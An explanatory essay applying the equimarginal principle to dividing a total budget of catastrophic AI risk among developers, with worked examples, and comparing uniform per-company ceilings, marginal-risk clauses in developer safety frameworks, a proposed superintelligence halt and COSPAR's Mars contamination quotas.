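# The equimarginal principle applied to allocating catastrophic AI risk

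## The rule, its arithmetic and its assumptions

The equimarginal principle is a rule from economics for dividing a limited resource among competing uses. Whoever divides the resource compares what each use would gain from one more small unit, and keeps moving units to the use that would gain most until no further move helps. Economists have applied the principle to time, money and pollution. Here the limited resource is the risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from an AI-designed weapon or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

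Suppose a society decides on the largest probability of AI catastrophe that it will accept over some stated period. Call this the risk total, R. It is shared among several uses, where a use is anything that adds risk: a developer (a company that trains AI models), a single model, a deployment or a training run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed economics preprint, distinguishes two sources of risk. Keeping a model of a given ability in service adds some risk every month. Training a stronger model adds some risk per step, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Both also bring benefits, and if R is small enough to limit them, allowing more risk to one use leaves less for the others. The society therefore has to decide how much of R each use should get.

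### From hours to smoke

Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a former Prussian civil servant, stated the principle in an 1854 treatise. He argued that a person without enough time to enjoy every pleasure fully should stop each one at the same intensity. This argument depends on an earlier claim in the book, that a pleasure weakens the longer it continues. Economists now call the claim about weakening pleasure Gossen's first law and the equimarginal principle his second. According to the HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, almost nobody noticed the treatise until 1878, when a professor in Manchester tracked down a copy at the British Museum.

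Gossen also gave a version for goods shared among several people, which *The Entwickelung According to Gossen* (van Daal, 2012) quotes from the English translation. The total value is greatest when the last "atom" of each commodity gives every recipient the same pleasure. Allocating AI risk requires this version because the uses belong to different companies. The economist Léon Walras objected that such a division ignores who owned the goods beforehand, and that only a state could impose it. The ownership objection is somewhat weaker when the good is permission to endanger everyone, which no developer obviously owns, but the objection about the state still applies.

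Economists extended the principle from pleasures to pollution around 1970. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, treated waste as an input to production, like labour or fuel. A factory can emit less without producing less, but it must then spend more on other inputs. Suppose a city wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions, and a further cut costs factory A a tenth of what it costs factory B. Ordering both to halve their emissions wastes money, because A could make some of B's cuts at a tenth of the price. The total cost of a given reduction is lowest when the last unit removed costs the same at every factory. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of these policies, credits Baumol and Oates with establishing this result for a uniform tax, and W. David Montgomery (1972) for tradable permits, which are transferable rights to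 emit.

The same reasoning has begun to appear in models of AI risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it either from paying customers or from research into stronger models. The better source is the one that removes more hazard per unit of service that customers lose. Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. In the model, each unit of computing power is worth more to customers when they have less of it, so once they have given up enough, research into stronger models becomes the better source. The paper is an unreviewed preprint with illustrative inputs, and it concerns choices inside one company, which is an easier problem than comparing several.

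### The derivation

Suppose a regulator has allocated all of R, and one more unit of risk would be worth 3 to developer A, while developer B would lose only 1 by giving up a unit. Moving a unit from B to A leaves total risk unchanged and raises total benefit by about 2. Further moves also raise total benefit while the gap lasts, but each one narrows it, because A's next unit is worth less than its last and B's remaining units are worth more. Once the gap has closed, no swap helps. A use that has been allocated no risk has none to give up, so the only requirement is that its first unit be worth no more than the other uses would lose by supplying it.

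To put this formally, write rᵢ for the risk allowed to use i, and Bᵢ(rᵢ) for its benefit curve, meaning the most benefit that the use can yield at that amount of risk. The word "most" matters. The curve presumes that the developer has already picked the least costly safeguards that keep its risk down to rᵢ. The slope of the curve, Bᵢ′(rᵢ), is the marginal benefit per unit of risk. The problem is then to

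maximise B₁(r₁) + B₂(r₂) + … + Bₙ(rₙ)

subject to r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R, with no rᵢ below zero.

The standard method attaches a price λ to each unit of risk and maximises

B₁(r₁) + … + Bₙ(rₙ) − λ(r₁ + … + rₙ − R).

Differentiating with respect to each rᵢ gives the rule:

- Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ for every use that receives some risk;
- Bᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every use that receives none;
- λ is zero if the uses leave part of R unspent, and otherwise zero or more.

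Strictly, these conditions only say that no small swap improves matters. Ruling out every other division takes diminishing returns, which means that each further unit brings a use less than the one before. The benefit curve is then concave, so it never rises above a straight line drawn along its slope at any point. Take any rival division s₁, …, sₙ that also respects R. For every use,

Bᵢ(sᵢ) ≤ Bᵢ(rᵢ) + λ(sᵢ − rᵢ).

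Adding these up shows that the rival's total benefit is at most the original total plus λ times the rival's total risk minus the original's. That λ term cannot be positive, because either the original division already uses all of R or λ is zero, so the rival's total benefit is no higher than the original's.

λ is the shadow price of risk, or the benefit lost if R shrinks by one unit. A use whose first unit of risk is worth less than λ should get none. In the pollution case, Baumol and Oates showed that a tax equal to λ leads every cost-minimising firm to emit the right amount of waste, without an official having to work out each firm's quota.

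### Three uses and 105 units

Let one unit be a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and let R be 105 units, or roughly one chance in 9,500. Three uses have benefit curves 4√r, 2√r and √r, measured in a common unit. The curves are invented, but they rise steeply at first and then flatten, as the rule requires.

A curve a√r has slope a/(2√r). Setting this equal to λ gives r = a²/(4λ²), so each use's share is proportional to the square of its coefficient. The squares are 16, 4 and 1, which sum to 21, and 105 divided by 21 is 5. The best split is therefore 80, 20 and 5.

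| Use | Benefit curve | Equal split: risk | Benefit | Slope | Best split: risk | Benefit | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4√r | 35 | 23.66 | 0.338 | 80 | 35.78 | 0.2236 |
| B | 2√r | 35 | 11.83 | 0.169 | 20 | 8.94 | 0.2236 |
| C | √r | 35 | 5.92 | 0.085 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.2236 |
| Total | | 105 | 41.41 | | 105 | 46.96 | |

The equal split forgoes about 12% of the attainable benefit. At that split, the slope is 0.338 for A and 0.085 for C, so moving a unit from C to A would add more benefit than it removes. The rule's gain over an equal split depends on how much the curves differ. If all three were identical, the equal split would already be the best one. In a water-pollution case that Baumol and Oates cite, uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls, so the gain can be much larger than 12%.

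Cutting R to 104 and dividing it in the same proportions lowers the total benefit from 46.96 to 46.73. The loss is about 0.224, which matches the shadow price λ of 0.2236. A fourth use that yields a constant 0.2 per unit would receive nothing, because 0.2 is below λ. As R grows, the marginal returns on the other three uses fall, and so does λ. The fourth use starts to receive units once R passes about 131, where λ reaches 0.2.

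Along a square-root curve, the average benefit per unit of risk is always exactly twice the slope, so a regulator who equalised averages instead of slopes would also arrive at 80, 20 and 5. The two methods agree here only because of the curves' shape. They give different results if the steady newcomer is replaced with a use D that yields 30 from its first 5 units, at 6 per unit, and nothing after that. The best plan then gives D 5 units and splits the other 100 among A, B and C in the same proportions as before, for a total benefit of 75.8. A sixth unit for D would add no benefit, even though D averages 6 per unit and the other three average 0.46. Equalising averages would give D about 49 units, 44 of them useless, and reduce the total to 64.3.

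At a corner, such as D's at 5 units, the slope changes abruptly and has no single value. The rule then requires that the last unit be worth at least λ (here 0.229) and the next unit no more than λ.

### Dividing the total and setting it

The derivation doesn't determine how large R should be. A regulator could follow the rule perfectly and still divide a total that is recklessly large or needlessly small. Baumol and Oates acknowledged the same gap, calling their pollution standards "somewhat arbitrary" and arguing in their defense that nobody could measure the marginal damage needed to calculate an ideal level.

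The shadow price λ can still help show whether R is the right size. R is too large if one more unit of risk does more expected harm than λ, and too small if it does less. This comparison requires an estimate of the harm. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025, preliminary draft) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, and avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10.

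In a country of 300 million people, one unit of risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone costs $3 billion. If the benefits in the three-use example are in billions of dollars, the shadow price is about $0.22 billion, so the last unit allocated costs more than thirteen times the benefit it brings. Under these curves, λ reaches $3 billion only when R falls to about 0.6 of a unit. The split of 80, 20 and 5 was therefore the best division of a total that was nearly 200 times too big. Because the benefits are invented, the example can't be used to find the right total for actual AI, but it does show that a total can be divided efficiently and still be far too large.

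The $10 figure can be disputed in both directions. It counts only people now alive, and Jones notes that any weight on future generations would raise it. But he also cites his earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality, which would make the benefit curves steeper. Jones also considers the related question of how much to spend on lowering the risk. For that question, the marginal condition does fix a level, because spending should rise until the last dollar is worth as much in risk removed as it would be in consumption. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

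Baumol and Oates suggested a more practical way to close the gap by starting with a rough standard and tightening it if it turns out to be cheap to meet. This could partly carry over to AI. A society could learn about λ from the benefits it forgoes under a tighter limit, without waiting for a catastrophe, though it would learn nothing about the harm side that way.

So far the total is mostly hypothetical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and found none that expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but left it unclear what chance of such harm it would accept. The policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety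 Policies* (2025) first covered, in August 2024, all relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. No one can divide such a threshold into shares. Those findings date from December 2025, and developers may have changed their policies since. In a 2026 statement, OpenAI still put the limit in words, saying it will slow or stop when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk".

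Governments have not supplied the number either, at least in the most relevant measures. Stelling and colleagues describe the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB-53 as requiring large developers to produce risk-management frameworks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

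Proposals go further. *CENTRY* (2026), a preprint on monitoring AI systems, writes an overall risk budget as the sum of budgets for data, hardware and models, and describes dividing it as a resource-allocation problem. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an example limit of less than 1% existential risk per month for each company. The project, which forecasts AI development, calls its proposals tentative. The limit applies to each company separately, whereas the equimarginal rule starts from a total for all of them. In the units used above, the 1% limit comes to 10,000 a month. The project compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour.

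### What the derivation assumes

The rule follows from five assumptions, each of which does identifiable work in the argument above.

1. Somebody fixes R and enforces it. The swap argument holds the total constant while it moves a unit from B to A. If B can go on taking the risk after losing permission for it, the swap adds A's new risk and removes nothing.

2. Returns diminish, and uses can take risk in any amount. The step that ruled out every rival division needs concave curves. Baumol and Oates attached the equivalent condition to their own proof. A training run that goes ahead whole or not at all has no slope to equalise.

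3. Risks add. For small independent risks this is nearly exact: with 80, 20 and 5 chances in a million, the probability of at least one catastrophe falls short of 105 in a million by about 0.002 of a unit. For large risks one has to add hazards instead of probabilities. As Gan works it out, a hazard of 1% a month for a year sums to 0.12, which means a probability of about 11%. If several developers share one hidden flaw, their risks are not independent and the simple sum is wrong.

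4. Uses do not affect one another. Each benefit curve has only its own rᵢ inside the brackets. If allowing A more risk changes what B can earn, or how much danger B's work creates, then A's slope leaves out part of what the extra unit does.

5. Whoever divides the risk knows the margins. A tax can spare the regulator from learning each firm's costs, but somebody must still measure what the tax falls on. An inspector can meter the smoke from a chimney. The chance that a particular model causes a catastrophe has to be estimated, and the rule needs something finer still: how much benefit one more unit of that chance would bring.

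## The case for fixed limits on every developer

The equimarginal rule lets a developer take a larger share of the total risk if it offers more benefit. A uniform ceiling sets the same maximum risk for every developer, so a company that could cure a disease with twice the allowance gets no more than a company that sells chatbots. Supporters can defend such a ceiling because it is simpler to run, or because offering a benefit should not give anyone the right to endanger others. These two defences lead to limits of very different sizes.

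### What the regulator no longer has to know

A uniform ceiling requires only an estimate of each developer's risk, while the equimarginal rule also requires an estimate of marginal benefit. Under a ceiling, an auditor checks whether a developer is above or below the limit, and nobody has to forecast benefits such as the value of a drug that hasn't been discovered yet.

Setting limits without regard to benefit also gives developers less to lobby over. Suppose the three uses in the earlier example, with benefit curves of 4√r for A, 2√r for B and √r for C, belong to separate developers, and the regulator believes their reports. If C claims a curve of 2√r, its share of the 105 units rises from 5 to 17.5, and its true benefit rises from 2.24 to 4.18.

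C's overstatement lowers total benefit only from 46.96 to 46.02, or 2%, whereas an equal split lowers it by about 12%. C would have to overstate its benefit almost fourfold before the equal split did better. The curves are invented, and the totals leave out what developers spend on lobbying. Still, the example suggests that fear of lobbying is a fairly weak reason for a uniform ceiling unless the lobbying is extreme. A price on risk would also restrain C, because it would have to pay for the extra units it gained by overstating its benefit.

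A ceiling on a company's total risk does leave the company free to divide that risk among its models in whatever way yields the most benefit. Suppose each of the three developers may take 35 units, and A runs two models with benefit curves 3.2√r and 2.4√r. A does best by giving the first model 22.4 units and the second 12.6, at which point one more unit is worth 0.338 on either. Divided this way, the two curves add up to A's overall curve of 4√r. A has equalised its own margins without any instruction from the regulator. However, C's last unit is still worth only 0.085, and C cannot transfer it to A, so margins remain unequal between companies.

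### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project proposes, as an example, limiting the existential risk from each company to 1% a month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access at every frontier company. They would estimate the existential risk that each company's operations will create over a coming period, and the government would apply the limit to a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The project regards this as probably the ideal regime, but also the one that needs the most preparation.

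The 1% figure comes from a worked example whose inputs are guesses. The example covers the period from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime would cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project calculates that, with three frontier companies, the remaining risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

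Readers can check the sum by adding hazards. A 40% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies. At 1% a month, a company reaches 0.17 in 17 months, about the length of the 18-month full-speed period. But the regime is supposed to slow development, and if it stretched that period to 30 months, the average would have to fall to 0.57% a month to keep the total probability at 40%. Three companies running at 1% for all 30 months would bring it to 59%. The project adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the cap would have to be above the average.

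The number of companies matters as much as the number of months. If risks add, three companies at the 1% ceiling would create a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year. If all six signatories of the White House accord operated at the ceiling, the chance would be 51%. A limit on each developer therefore doesn't determine the total risk. A company could double its allowance by splitting in two, unless the regulator counted the halves together.

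The project itself describes the threshold as enormously high. A 1% risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is, per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, and the failure in question would permanently disempower humanity and possibly kill everyone. The project argues in defence that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when each model helps to build the next.

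It also raises doubts about the regime. The scheme needs accurate assessors, and companies will press them to rate their AIs as safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the judgment was biased. A focus on the coming months may also give companies too little reason to fund safety research whose benefits come years later. So the practical case for the ceiling is weaker than it looks. The ceiling removes the need to argue about benefit, but it gives companies and governments a reason to try to influence the assessments of risk.

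A regulator who mainly wanted something easy to audit would limit computing power instead. The project's simpler option would make each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Inspectors can check those shares far more easily than a probability. But the shares are only loosely connected to danger, and a company gains nothing under them by switching to a safer design. Under the risk ceiling, companies would have a reason to agree on AI algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, because the switch would lower every company's assessed risk.

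### When a ceiling meets a deadline

Because the limit applies month by month, a company that takes 0.2% in March can't take 1.8% in April. Shifting risk from March to April would hardly change the total probability of catastrophe, since hazards add across months as they do across companies. Under the equimarginal rule, the company should make the shift if the same risk produced more benefit in April. The monthly limit forbids it because danger may be concentrated at the end.

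*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, builds a model on the AI Futures Project's example and adds its own illustrative assumptions. On the full-speed path, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. A month at the hazard rate reached by then would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. A company with a single risk budget for the whole period could save most of it for those last months, when a regulator would have the least time to react, but a monthly ceiling prevents that.

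A monthly ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk. Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. If they ran at that limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than the 75% at full speed. In his simulations the total stays far lower, because a limit tight enough for the last and most dangerous model is above the hazard in earlier months. He notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. A regulator worried about both problems could impose both a cumulative budget and a monthly cap.

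Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both to keep to the ceiling and not to fall behind. In his model, a deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. He takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan chooses a value that reproduces the project's fall from 75% to 40%. At that value, a month of research at the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

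From there he derives a minimum that no policy can escape:

1. Without any safety research, simply operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The 18 months of full-speed development plus the 12 months of permitted delay give 30 months in all.

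If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2 divided by 30) times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. This test is generous because it leaves no computing power for building the model.

Gan also describes a policy that works under somewhat better conditions. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, the company can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it spends the rest on safety. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is an open question whether both promises can be kept. With the AI Futures Project's own 1% per company in place of 1.6%, these thresholds rise to roughly 0.64 and 0.77.

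The guarantee reduces the value customers receive. At a productivity of 0.69, they receive no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, customers could lose as little as 4.1% over five years. All of this assumes that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge fades as models get stronger, the policy requires research to be more productive than the fitted value.

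If safety research turns out to be weak, a ceiling enforced by slowing development would require a longer delay. The delay would be 25 months at half the fitted research productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A slowdown can also be harmful if research produces little, because dangerous models then stay in service for longer. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the ceiling's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranged from a decrease of 74 percentage points to an increase of 24.

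A government in that position would probably relax the limit, and the AI Futures Project plans for this. It suggests setting the limit at whatever level the United States could reach on its own, and loosening it if China speeds up. No single company's benefits could then justify loosening the limit, but the country's interest in staying ahead could. This may well be sensible policy, though the limit would still depend on benefits.

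### People who bear the risk and gain little

The moral defence of fixed limits starts from the fact that the equimarginal rule adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to risk-benefit analysis in general on this ground. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic value to the whole population exceeds the health risks it creates. The people who live next to it bear all of those risks and get a much smaller share of the gains. The factory still passes a standard risk-benefit analysis, because a large enough advantage to some people can always outweigh a disadvantage to others.

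In another of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson argues that a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one individual unfairly.

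The repairman is a poor model for AI catastrophe, which would harm nearly everyone at once. The factory is a closer one, because it also puts some people at risk mostly for the benefit of others. But the factory endangers a small group and benefits many people, whereas an AI company may endanger the whole world while much of the benefit goes to its owners and customers.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a method that makes the complaint more exact. The analyst sorts everyone concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The managers of an AI company decide about the risk and benefit from it, but they are also exposed, since they would die in the catastrophe too. A farmer who never uses the company's products is exposed, gains little and decides nothing.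 An appeal to consent is meant to protect people in her position.

It is hard to derive a particular ceiling from this complaint, for reasons Hansson himself gives. If people had a strict right not to be exposed to any risk of death by others, nobody could drive a car through a town. If the right applied only above some probability, someone would have to choose the cut-off, and Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, answers that theories of rights offer no way to do so. A tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no minimum size for wrongs, so any minimum probability has to come from somewhere else. Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't work either, because each person could veto everyone else's driving and heating, and they would all block one another. No one has shown what people would agree to in an imaginary contract, because they might reasonably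 follow different rules for facing risk.

A uniform ceiling of 1% is a probability cut-off, so it is open to the same objection. The number came from a guess about what the United States could achieve without losing its lead, not from a theory of rights. It is also far above the levels that people usually treat as too small to worry about. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A single company at the AI Futures ceiling would impose 100 times that last level of risk in its first month.

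Hansson's own solution is that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic plausibly qualifies, because most of the people whom cars endanger also gain from transport. AI would qualify only if the farmer also gained from it. At the earlier figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death, a company at the ceiling would have to deliver $30 trillion of benefit every month, spread evenly, to make the exposure worthwhile for everyone in a country of 300 million, and no company comes near that. The moral defence therefore supports a ceiling thousands of times lower than the one in the practical proposal, or a ban.

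### An allotment of zero

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for the ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers have dealt with the catastrophic risks, which they expect could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

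Scher and colleagues' proposed halt gives superintelligence no share of the total risk, however large the expected benefits. The equimarginal rule can also give a use no risk, but only if its first unit of risk is worth less than λ in the earlier derivation. Scher and colleagues do not make this comparison between developers, but they do weigh costs and benefits in deciding whether to recommend a halt. They concede that a halt would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They recommend it because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Their refusal to trade this risk for benefits therefore depends on their estimate of the danger, and someone who thought the danger much smaller could accept their reasoning but reject the halt.

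The halt would not eliminate AI risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, smaller ones would need neither, and people could keep using existing AI systems. The upper limit is just below the computation used for some recent models, and DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the limit. The ceiling is again uniform, and it applies to computation because inspectors can find and monitor the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable over time, so a fixed limit would permit more risk each year.

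### What a capped total settles

Defenders of the equimarginal rule have a good reply to part of the moral case. Once society has fixed R, someone who would die in the catastrophe faces the same danger however the developers divide R. In the three-use example, her risk is 105 in a million whether A holds 35 units or 80. Giving the developers equal shares lowers the total benefit without making her safer. A limit on each company with no limit on the total is worse for her, because every new company adds to her risk, so if the aim is to protect the people exposed, the cap should apply to the total.

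This seems right about exposure if the catastrophe would reach everyone. It is less convincing for a disaster confined to one region. If A's accidents would mostly kill people in one country and C's would mostly kill people in another, moving units from C to A shifts the danger from the second country to the first, and a worldwide total would not show the change.

The reply also does not settle who receives the benefit. Moving from the equal split to the best one raises A's benefit by 12.1 and lowers B's by 2.9 and C's by 3.7. If the farmer uses only C's products, she faces the same risk as before but loses 62% of the benefit she was getting in return. A could compensate everyone who loses and still gain 5.5, but the rule does not require it to. A tax on risk, with the revenue shared among everyone exposed, would meet much of this objection while keeping margins equal.

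Consent is the hardest part to answer. A cap limits how much danger other people may impose on the farmer, but neither a cap nor a uniform ceiling gives her a say in choosing R. Democratic governments often make decisions about dangerous technology for people who disagree with them, and Hansson's point about vetoes suggests that they could hardly do otherwise. But a government can at most claim to speak for its own citizens, and the people exposed to an AI catastrophe live in every country.

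### Quotas for contaminating Mars

Space agencies once combined a capped total with shares that did not depend on benefit. In the 1960s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars and ruin the search for life there. The international Committee on Space Research, COSPAR, settled on a maximum chance of 1 in 1,000 that a planet would be contaminated during the whole period of exploration. As NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) recounts, COSPAR then divided this figure among countries:

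| Recipient | Permitted probability of contamination | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| All other nations together | 1.2 in 10,000 | 12% |

Equal shares for the two superpowers look more like a diplomatic settlement than the result of asking what each would learn from one more unit of risk. But the arrangement had an advantage over a separate ceiling for each developer, because countries that began launching rockets later had to share the last 12% and so did not increase the total risk allowed.

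Within the American share, a NASA official divided the risk among missions by their type and the number of similar flights the agency expected, and adjusted the shares as results came in. The two Viking missions to Mars first received 0.72 in 10,000 each. After earlier Mariner flights went well, NASA raised the pair's combined allowance to 2 in 10,000, nearly half of the national quota. A monthly ceiling would not have allowed this increase, because unused risk does not carry over.

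The scheme depended on voluntary compliance. Tennen (2002), in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, describes it as scientific self-regulation without the force of law. It also required knowing the probability that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars, which nobody knew. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* reports that estimates of this probability varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. In 1984, COSPAR dropped the overall limit and adopted categories that tie precautions to the type of mission and its destination. Although the quotas did not require anyone to measure benefit, the difficulty of measuring risk was enough to make them fail.

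Critics had also questioned whether strict limits on one country achieved much. *Planetary Contamination II*, a paper on Soviet and American practice, warned that such limits could greatly increase the cost and complexity of a planetary program without significantly reducing the chance of contamination. It compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where each country's policy has to reflect what the others do. It argued that COSPAR should estimate how many living microbes had already reached Mars and Venus, and how many more would arrive on Soviet missions alone over the next decade or so, before recommending a limit.

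## The case for counting only the risk a developer adds

The complaint about Soviet spacecraft has a close counterpart in AI policy, the marginal-risk test. Under this test, a developer judges its model by how much risk it adds to a world where rivals' models already exist, and goes ahead if the addition is small. The test's name makes it easy to confuse with the equimarginal rule, since both concern an addition. But the equimarginal rule compares the benefit that one more unit of risk would bring to different uses.

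### Four baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines marginal risk as a difference from some baseline and absolute risk as the total amount. Marginal risk is generally easier to estimate. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record for estimating absolute risk, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model.

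The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that once a company's new model is on sale, the yearly risk of an AI-assisted biological attack will be 50 units, where a unit is again a one-in-a-million chance. With invented figures for the alternatives, the same model can appear to add anything from 5 units to 40:

| Baseline | Risk in that world | Risk the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
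| No AI | 10 | 40 |
| Only the models available in 2023 | 12 | 38 |
| The company's previous model is the newest on sale | 30 | 20 |
| A competitor already sells a similar model | 45 | 5 |

Developers and testers use several of these baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would need in that world. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the version before it.

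Using an early baseline can attribute to a company risk that its rivals created, while using the competitor baseline can leave risk attributed to no one. If two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and a terrorist needs only one of them, withdrawing either model alone doesn't reduce the risk. Under the competitor baseline, each company therefore adds zero risk, even though the two together created all of it.

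Other industries use marginal risk, but rarely in this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find an occasional parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict oversight.

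### What the companies have promised

Thirteen developers had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under a 2024 revision, however, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

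OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) described the change as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, announce the adjustment, judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and stay more protective than the rival.

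The other four companies were vaguer. Google DeepMind said that it might adjust the security around a model if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that condition would exempt both unguarded models in the terrorist example. Microsoft and Amazon considered what a model adds to tools already available, which might include rivals' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published this wording in February 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025, and all four may have revised it since.

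Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The version that took effect in July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. If it relies partly on a marginal-risk argument while industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to get governments to regulate. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

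Anthropic's strongest promises about delay now depend on its rivals. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
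- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation the marginal-risk test is for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the list, but it doesn't promise to.

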